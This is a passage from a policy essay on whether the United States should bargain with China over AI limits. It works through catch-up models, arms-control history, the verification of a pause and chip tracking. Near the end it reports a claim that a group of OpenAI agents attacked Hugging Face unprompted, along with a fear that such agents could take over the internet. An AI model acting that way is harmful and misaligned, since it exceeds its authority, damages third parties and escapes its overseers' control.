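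The chance to ban MIRVs was probably real in 1968 and much smaller by 1970, though nobody can be sure because Washington never offered a ban without inspectors. The American government also had less reason to want MIRVs than it first thought, because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept Soviet missile defences small. This removed the original military purpose of MIRVs two years after the first ones entered service.

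### How quickly a follower closes the gap

In both cases the leader kept going while the follower caught up. A leader that instead stopped, alone or under an agreement, would want to know how long its lead would last. Gan gives a formula for this in his model of AI competition.

The follower in the model makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, at a speed a. It also learns from the leader through diffusion, and each month this closes a fixed share d of the remaining gap G. The follower's total speed is therefore a + dG. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

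(1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the leader is 6 units ahead and both sides have been advancing by 1 unit a month, so the lead is six months. The follower gets 0.2 of each unit from its own research and 0.8 from the leader, so diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the gap each month (0.8 divided by 6). The ratio dG/a is 4, so the catch-up time after the leader stops is ln(1 + 4) divided by 0.133, or about 12 months, twice the lead. The table shows the gap over that period.

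| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Follower's monthly progress | Part learned from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The follower slows down as it closes the gap, because it has less left to learn from the leader. After six months, it still has almost a third of the gap to close. If it had made all its progress through its own research, it would have kept its original speed and caught up in that time.

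A pause can therefore last longer than the raw lead suggests, but only against a follower that depends heavily on the leader. In Gan's full model, research speeds up over time because computing power grows and better AI helps with research. If the leader pauses, a follower that is six months behind, has equal computing power and learns nothing from the leader catches up in only 4.4 months.

The lead and the catch-up time are assumptions from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan worked backwards to find how much diffusion would make both figures true. With a six-month lead, diffusion would have to supply 80 per cent of the follower's progress, or 81 per cent in the full model. The share is 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead. A six-month lead would also imply 58 per cent if the true catch-up time were nine months. Nobody has measured this share,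 so it is not independent evidence that a pause would be safe.

A leader that wants more time could try to slow the follower's own research or reduce diffusion. Gan finds that when the catch-up time is twice the lead, a small cut in one adds as much time as the same percentage cut in the other. With a six-month lead, a 10 per cent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. This equivalence does not hold for larger cuts. In the full model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

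### Slowing down and speeding up

A leader may prefer to slow down rather than stop. Whether it stays ahead depends on how its pace compares with that of the follower's own research, which is 0.2 units a month in the example.

If the leader halves its speed to 0.5 units a month, the gap shrinks from 6 units towards 2.25 and levels off there. At that distance the follower learns 0.3 units a month from the leader and discovers 0.2 itself, so the two sides move at the same speed. The leader stays ahead, but if it then stopped completely, the follower would draw level in about 7 months, compared with 12 if the leader had stopped at the start.

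If the leader slows to 0.1 units a month, less than the follower's own research adds, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months. If the leader advances at exactly 0.2 units a month, the follower keeps getting closer but never passes it. After two years at that pace, the leader would still have a small lead, but if it stopped advancing, the follower would catch up in about five weeks.

The margin is wider in Gan's full model, where the leader normally uses half of its computing power for research. It could cut this to about 0.9 per cent and stay ahead, because the follower's own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level of AI, and the model assumes that research speed grows with the square root of the computing power used. A leader that used 0.5 per cent of its computing power for research and a quarter for safety would lose its lead after about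 20 months. These figures would change greatly if the follower were better at research than the scenario assumes.

Diffusion also limits what a leader can gain by racing. Suppose the leader doubles its speed to 2 units a month. The gap more than doubles, to 13.5 units, but the follower speeds up because it has more to learn from. At the leader's new pace, its lead in time grows only from six months to 6.75. However fast the leader goes in this example, that lead settles below 7.5 months. Racing increases catch-up time more, to about 17 months, because a follower that far behind would take longer to close the gap by itself once the leader stopped.

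In the model, knowledge also leaks steadily, but in the nuclear cases it leaked in bursts. The Soviet Union learned a great deal about the atomic bomb from one spy and one published report, but little about the hydrogen bomb until the Americans showed that one could work. A halt gains extra time only if the follower needs the leader's discoveries to keep advancing. If most Soviet progress on the hydrogen bomb came from Soviet research, an American halt in 1952 would not have delayed the Soviet bomb by much.

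### Money and organisation

A follower may also know how a technology works but be unable to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the ability to adopt a military innovation depends largely on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational change includes changes to an armed force's training, career paths and idea of what it is for.

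Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and other navies could see roughly how it worked. But to use carriers, a navy had to train pilots, develop new tactics and promote officers who understood aircraft. Few countries have done this on a large scale. The Soviet Union, which matched the United States in missiles, did not have a carrier that could operate conventional jet fighters until around 1990.

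Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require less reorganisation, so in Horowitz's account money is the larger obstacle. The Soviet Union caught up quickly in 1955 and 1975 partly because it had already paid for the laboratories, reactors and test sites that a hydrogen bomb needed, and for the large missiles that made MIRVs so useful.

Wealth only partly explains how fast a country catches up. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic bomb. France, which was much richer, took eight and a half years to get from its first atomic test in 1960 to a hydrogen bomb. It gave the hydrogen bomb a lower priority for much of that time, and its scientists were slow to find a working design.

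In Gan's model, Horowitz's argument means that the diffusion rate depends partly on the follower. The same leak might help a state with money and trained engineers close a tenth of the gap in a month but do almost nothing for a state without them. To know how long its lead will last, a leader has to study both how many plans it has lost and what its rival could do with them.

The need to reorganise can also work against the leader. Britain was first with carriers, but its senior admirals had built their careers on battleships, and for most of the interwar period the air force controlled the navy's aircraft. By 1941 Japan and the United States, which had both learned from British experience, had better carrier fleets.

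## Hidden progress and secret breakout

The catch-up formula assumes that the leader knows where the follower stands, but both sides hide some of their progress. A leader that hides an advance has trouble using it in negotiations. A follower that hides one may be closer than it looks when talks begin, or may cheat after signing.

### When a leader keeps its advantage secret

A secret advance can prevent a deal. In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize, a leader that knows its lead will last ten years wants at least 65 per cent. A follower that cannot see the advance expects to catch up in three years, so it will concede no more than 63 per cent.

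The leader could tell the follower about its advance, but the follower might not believe the claim or might find a way to counter the advance. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, distinguish secrets that can lose their value once revealed from ordinary military secrets. A new tank still works after the enemy hears about it, whereas a method of disabling enemy missiles through a software flaw may stop working as soon as the enemy finds the flaw.

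Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state in a long peacetime competition can gain by revealing some of its secret capabilities, which scholars had mostly assumed states would always hide. A state should be more willing to reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and if its rival would be slow to respond. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence messages to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other sources, and the Soviet Union would have needed considerable time and money to change its communications.

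Long's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021) explains why revealing a capability during a crisis is less useful. The rival can back down, fix the exposed weakness, and return to the dispute two years later. The state that revealed its secret gains much only if it can make the rival's concession permanent. A treaty is one way to try, so a leading state that plans to reveal a capability has a reason to prepare terms first.

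The United States tried both approaches with its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s it kept this ability secret, because it had few other sources of early warning of a major war and expected the Soviet Union to build quieter submarines if it found out. Then John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold the secret to Moscow. The Soviet Union developed longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where its forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

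By the 1980s, American admirals were publicly describing their regained ability to Congress. They believed the Soviet Union could not easily build quieter submarines even if it knew why it needed them. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow "the mountain" of American industrial strength and convince it that the mountain was too high to climb.

Long thinks the second approach worked fairly well, but the evidence is mixed. Cote's history of the submarine contest dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s, so the Soviet Union may have been solving the problem while the admirals were saying it couldn't. Walker's spying may also explain less than it seems to, because, as Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*, the Soviet navy had long preferred defence, and better missiles let it stay near home.

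Holmes suggests a middle course, in which a state shows what a weapon can do and hides how it works. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft were hard to detect while feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure, according to Green and Long's 2017 essay, though that doesn't prove the aircraft deterred anyone.

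Disclosing a hidden advance is riskier when the follower is trying to build the same thing, because knowing that it is possible may be most of the help the follower needs. A leader can use some secrets without revealing them, as the United States did in 1921 when it used codebreaking to learn how much Japan would concede. But a secret about the leader's own strength can't change a follower's offer until the follower knows about it.

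### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The American programme was probably ahead of the Soviet one, although Washington knew little about Soviet work. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons, and they did not want to encourage a weapon that poorer countries could afford.

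His decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that outwardly made vaccines and medicines. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant strains. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

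In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists thought the meat story plausible. The best information came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted the biological weapons programme, and Russia declared that it had continued until March of that year. The Soviet Union and then Russia had been breaking the treaty for all 17 years since it came into force.

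Soviet leaders may have cheated partly because they thought the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former American diplomat, later argued that an American deception operation had fed Moscow false reports that the United States was continuing its programme in secret. If he is right, the operation helped cause the Soviet violation. The treaty gave the United States no procedure for proving that it had ended its programme.

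Seventeen years of Soviet and Russian cheating did the United States little harm. The United States had decided to give up biological weapons before it had a treaty, and it relied on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. This deterrent did not depend on discovering the Soviet programme early. A leading state that gives up a weapon it depends on has no such protection, so it needs to detect cheating while it can still respond.

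### Why a state may refuse inspectors

If secret cheating were the only problem, the two sides could let inspectors go anywhere at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) shows that, in its model, some agreement would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A side that discovered a violation at once would be no worse off than if it had never signed, and until then both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

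States find it hard to accept inspectors because inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may reveal where its guards stand, how to bomb it, or that its tanks do not work. An agreement must allow enough inspection to reassure one side without making the other easier to attack.

Suppose a country will sign only if it has a 60 per cent chance of catching its rival cheating, and each base its inspectors can visit adds 10 percentage points to that chance. It then needs access to six bases. Suppose each visit also reveals enough to raise the country's chance of winning a war by 5 points, and a rise of more than 20 points would tempt it to attack. The rival can then safely open only four bases, so they cannot agree. If each visit raised the country's chance of winning by only 2 points, the rival could safely open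 ten bases, more than the six needed for an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain Iraq's behaviour after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. In their account, it feared that the United States would use what inspectors saw to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear was reasonable, since American officials later told newspapers that American spies had worked on the inspection teams. But Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, so the trade-off was probably only part of his reason.

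They find the same problem between the world wars. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover weaknesses in British forces. Governments were able to limit battleships partly because spies could count them from outside.

The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show how much of the spending an agreement could have prevented, because states that disliked inspection usually had other objections.

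### Technologies with civilian uses

The trade-off is harsher for technologies whose civilian and military versions look alike, because inspectors need to see more. Inspectors can tell a battleship from a cargo ship by its armour and heavy guns, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

When a country uses a technology for many purposes, it also risks more by admitting inspectors. Nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's armed forces and economy, so a visit reveals little about its tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why so many countries let international inspectors into them. In 1967 West German officials worried about Soviet industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspection would reassure Moscow that they were not secretly building a bomb.

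When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, because a vehicle that can visit a satellite can also damage one. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. The talks produced no agreement. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft closely enough would reveal too much about other American systems.

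Artificial intelligence resembles satellites more than uranium, because the same model can write business software or help to attack a computer network, and companies and armed forces are putting AI into almost everything they do. To confirm that a model has no military use, an inspector might have to examine how it works, which is what its owner most wants to protect. States could limit what they do with AI instead of what they build, but a rival would then discover a violation only after the damage was done. Limits on training the largest models would be easier to verify, because training them takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings.

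### Gan's game of cheating and monitoring

Gan's model combines the catch-up formula with the problem of cheating. Two governments consider a 36-month pause in AI development, and each can keep to it or secretly continue. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries expect to share control equally if both pause or both race, so a country that survives gets a total of 3 in either case. If only one country advances and the other does not respond, the one that advances gets all the control, for a total of 5.

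The danger also depends on how many countries advance. Gan puts the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything at 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces the value to a country by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. These assumptions produce the following values for each country.

| What happens | Calculation | Value to the country |
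|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 80% × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 90% × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 60% × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, a country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses or advances. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

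Monitoring makes cheating risky. If inspectors find the secret project in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Otherwise, the cheater gets 3.2. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. Monitoring can therefore deter a rational government even if it misses about two violations in three.

Inspectors must find the violation within the response window, which in this game is the time a cheating follower would need to reach the leader's frozen position. At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months. To have a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret project in that time, inspectors must work at a rate that would uncover one after 31 months on average. If the window were six months, they would have to work twice as fast. For the same 32 per cent chance, the required monthly discovery rate is 0.383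 divided by the window in months.

Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will accept a cost greater than its gain from the agreement. That gain is 1.5, the difference between 2.5 for a pause and 1.0 for a race. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times the monthly rate of discovery, so the highest rate either will accept is 1.5 divided by 27, or 0.0556. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383 divided by 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

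| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The window passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than the agreement was worth.

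### Why the window shrinks during a freeze

The response window shrinks during the pause, even though the capability gap stays the same, because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which would double a country's research speed in a year. The time a cheating follower needs to catch up would fall by less than half over that year, because the follower would still learn much of what it needed from the leader's existing work.

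If computing power doubled every three months instead, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. In the model, the window would not shrink if the agreement also stopped the growth of computing power, but both countries would have to give up more.

Halving the cost of monitoring would cut the critical window to 3.45 months and let the agreement last through month 31.8. After that, the scheduled end of the pause would arrive before a secret project could catch up. Doubling the cost would raise the critical window to 13.8 months, so the agreement could not start. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, the agreement would last until month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

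Agreement is most difficult between near-equal rivals. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it could catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but long enough at half the cost. Gan finds that the agreement would last until month 25.5 if both countries also committed to the same verified research on AI safety. A pause would then be less dangerous, so each country would gain more by keeping to it.

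### What the result depends on

Month 18.9 is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Gan chose most of the numbers that produce it. Several assumptions matter especially:

- Nobody has measured what survival and control are worth to a government, or what monitoring would cost.
- A follower wins a decisive advantage by passing the leader's frozen position. In Gan's wider model, the leader can wait out a 36-month pause, restart, and still finish first.
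- Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and both governments believe what they find.
- A secret advance by the leader would take 12 months to become decisive, however many chips it had. If that time also shrank as computing power grew, the agreement would last only until month 12.4.
- Inspection costs money but reveals nothing useful in a war.
- Governments decide at one review at a time, so the hope of future agreements does not discourage cheating.

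Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, treat the cost of inspectors as negligible and the secrets they might reveal as the main obstacle. In reality, a government would have to both pay for inspectors and risk revealing secrets, so Gan's dates may be too late even if his other numbers are right.

Monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating also falls short of what most governments would accept, because an attempted breakout would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. Even if the calculated incentives were enough to deter cheating, a senator deciding whether to approve the treaty would probably ask how often inspectors would catch a cheat. By Gan's formula, raising the chance of discovery to 50 per cent would cost each country 1.56 at the start of the pause, which is more than the agreement is worth to it. Raising it to 90 per cent would cost 5.2.

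A greater danger of catastrophe does not necessarily help either, although a shared danger made it easier to agree in the earlier bargaining example. Gan also runs his game with the much higher risks in the scenario behind his model, where a race from the start ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At those risks, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so the follower would have no reason to fear its response. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

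Even when the payoffs could support an agreement, a country that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too. The game shows when an agreement could hold, but not whether two suspicious governments would trust it.

### What inspectors could check in AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the fullest recent proposal for checking compliance with an AI agreement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The proposal would ban training any model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Some existing models already exceed the higher limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times as many operations.

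The plan depends on counting chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments could track new chips from the factory. They would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence, informers and surprise inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

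A rough calculation shows why the limit on unmonitored chips is so low. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand hidden chips would need about a month. Inspectors could therefore ignore a small office but would have to quickly find a cluster of a thousand chips, which is small compared with the largest data centres.

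| What to check | How inspectors could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, visits | Chips that owners hid before tracking began |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Small sites, or rooms inside military bases |
| Training runs | Direct access to chips at known sites | Runs on hidden chips, or training disguised as ordinary use |
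| Algorithms | Interviews and informers | An idea known to a few researchers |
| Unreleased models | Records of training runs | A finished model that someone has copied to another site |

At first, inspectors would probably need continuous access to the chips, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Under the proposal, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could eventually detect the difference, so that fewer visits would be needed. The chips that Aarne and Petrie propose have a similar purpose.

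Algorithms are much harder to check than chips, because a better training method may fit in a short document and researchers can memorise it. The proposal would ban research that makes AI more capable and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for 15 years before a senior defector described it.

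Undetected progress in algorithms also weakens a limit on computing power. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. After two years, a country could stay just under the limit and still train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start.

Unreleased models complicate talks even before anyone has broken a promise. A rival can test a public model but has to guess what a laboratory is using privately. A hidden model can therefore make a follower look further behind than it is, or a leader look less far ahead. Training records would help, but a country might refuse to share them because they could reveal its methods.

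The institute believes that its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. It accepts that inspection could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead. No government has tried anything like this on the necessary scale. The evidence so far suggests that inspectors could check large, declared training runs fairly well but would have much less success with small projects and new ideas.

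### Whether to talk before knowing more

A leader that is unsure of a follower's progress may demand too much. Suppose the leader thinks the follower is equally likely to be one year or ten years from catching up, while the follower knows which. In the example of the divided prize, a follower one year away would concede up to 58 per cent, and a follower ten years away up to 75 per cent. The leader can safely ask for 58. If it asks for 75, it has an even chance of getting it. Suppose also that a refusal ends the talks and leaves the leader with a race worth 48 per cent to it. Asking for 75 is then worth 61.5 per cent on average, which is more than 58, so the leader asks for 75 and the talks fail half the time.

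The leader's best choice changes if racing could cause an accident that costs each side another 10 per cent of the prize a year. The follower would then concede 68 or 85 per cent, and the race would be worth only 38 per cent to the leader. Demanding 68 per cent is safe, while gambling on 85 still averages only 61.5. A leader unsure of its rival therefore has good reason to offer moderate terms early if it thinks the race itself is dangerous, and much less reason if it doesn't.

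Uncertainty about cheating can favour delay if verification is improving. Coe and Vaynman compare Johnson's failed missile freeze of 1964 with SALT I in 1972. They argue that by the 1970s the superpowers no longer needed inspectors on the ground to count each other's launchers. The superpowers also failed to limit intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, then banned them in 1987 with intrusive inspections, after both had come to see those inspections as less threatening.

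The Soviet Union had also caught up by 1972, and it had a new leader by 1987. Vaynman has since argued that political changes such as a new leader can themselves make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). A government can hardly plan around a rival's change of leader, but it can decide in advance to test the rival's position again when one happens.

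Verifying an AI agreement could become easier or harder with time. Better devices on chips might halve the cost of monitoring, which would add about a year to the agreement in Gan's example. But according to the institute's proposal, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, owners will spread existing chips more widely, and AI may begin to improve itself quickly. Chips that leave the factory before tracking starts are also the hardest to find.

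A leader can start talking before it settles all this. It can propose a shared count of chips and trials of inspection methods while it waits to see whether stricter limits are possible. Such talks reveal little about its algorithms and help it estimate how long it would have to respond if the other side cheated. The United States took eight years to go from the freeze proposal to SALT I. By then it could verify a limit without inspectors, but it had fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union.

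## Whether the United States should bargain over AI limits now

Most estimates from 2026 put the United States between three and nine months ahead of China in AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November that year and agreed to communicate better about the technology's risks, but neither government has announced an agreed limit on what it may build. Whether Washington should seek one now depends partly on how long the American lead is, which nobody can measure very precisely.

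### Estimates of the American lead

Researchers usually measure the American lead by counting the months between a leading Chinese model and the first American model that did as well on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, from America's Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were three to six months behind the best models. Many open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware wrote in late November that the gap might have grown to nine months.

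Other estimates are less specific about what they compare. McGuire ran American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he put China as a whole eight months behind the United States in the spring. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the American lead at several months or more and called all such estimates uncertain.

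Test scores can give very different impressions of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a collection of tests, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). But on a British-American test of cyberattack ability in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

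| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, spring 2026 | The two countries in general | 8 months |
| British-American study, July | Skill at cyberattacks | 32.2 against 76.2 per cent |
| Mozilla, September | Open-weight models and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October | LiveBench scores | 3 per cent |
| Epoch AI, autumn | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
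| Tom's Hardware, late November | Chinese models and the best Western ones | Up to 9 months |

How many months a gap in scores represents depends on how fast scores are rising. On an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best American model recently scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. That 18-point gap would represent nine months if the leading models gained two points a month, and six months if they gained three.

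Knowing whether the lead is growing would be more useful, but we can't tell that from the estimates either, because they use different methods and a single release can change them. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### What the estimates miss

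Public tests mostly compare models that companies have released. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and the company reports that Chinese companies are also starting to keep their best models private. If American companies held a new model for three months before releasing it and Chinese companies held theirs for one, a public gap of seven months would mean a real gap of nine.

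Distillation, training a model on a rival's outputs, makes the lead harder to interpret. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If the agencies are right, Chinese progress would slow whenever American progress did, so China's catch-up time could be much longer than the lead, as in Gan's formula.

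American companies have since made distillation harder, partly by hiding more of their models' reasoning. If the gap now widens, that would be some evidence that distillation mattered. But Washington also tightened its chip controls that autumn, so it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

When Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the American lead over China is also a rough limit on how long a dangerous capability stays out of public hands. If they match an American model after seven months and publish theirs, anyone can use it and remove its safeguards, however carefully the American company guarded the original. Nobody can recall a published model, so an agreement about releases would have to apply before publication.

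Counting the chips in China is also misleading. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones, partly because Chinese companies have also bought American chips, smuggled them, and rented time on them in other countries.

### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department filed a rule against that kind of renting. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export because the customer receives no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

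Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, these would take a little over five weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal. A model that needed a hundred times as many operations would take about ten years. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for smaller projects, but hardly enough from one data centre to train a leading model.

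The American government was divided over the rule. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's own export office announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

Early reports suggest that the rule is having an effect. Zhipu has allegedly delayed new models, and data centres elsewhere in Asia have computing power they can't rent out. But these reports cover only a few weeks, and the controls may encourage China to make more of its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, while it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,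 Bessent says* (2026). He thought China's chips were probably many years behind.

### Discussing a slowdown now

The main proposal to start immediately came from a liberal think tank shortly before the September talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss slowing the development of the most capable models. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had recently signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to do this. The think tank did not expect a treaty, and it suggested five more modest results:

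- a hotline for urgent AI safety problems;
- a narrow definition of a threat serious enough to require slowing down;
- a working group with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control;
- a statement by the two presidents committing them to further talks.

The think tank bases its case on self-interest. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that nobody controlled could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries most about an American company releasing such a system under pressure from competitors and investors. If both governments fear the race itself, they should accept a wider range of terms, as in the earlier bargaining example.

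Xi has called for AI that is "always under human control", which suggests some concern. But a follower has a reason to exaggerate the danger if doing so might slow the leader, so his public statements are weak evidence of what China would accept.

The United States would give up little under the proposal to publish safety research. The Center for American Progress would support publishing some of it even if China did not reciprocate, because a safer Chinese model is better for everyone. The Center is right about most safety research, but methods for making a model follow instructions reliably can also make it more useful, including to an army.

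### Widening the lead first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to slow down, but with the American lead kept as large as possible. He gave two reasons for urgency in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

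Amodei proposed three steps: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, but Amodei was less sure how far the third was possible.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will "pull ahead". Amodei also thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. By his reasoning, the United States would need a lead of a year or two to take that time alone. In May, Anthropic had hoped to secure a similar lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead of seven months would not be enough unless China slowed down too, either by agreement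 or because it had less to copy.

McGuire gives the fullest argument for increasing the lead before seeking an agreement. He believes Beijing sees talks about AI safety mainly as a way to get American technology. To the only earlier round of talks, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He would therefore keep the talks narrow, leave chip controls out of them, and close every loophole in those controls. He argues that if China saw a wide and rapidly growing gap, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI and accept limits on its own.

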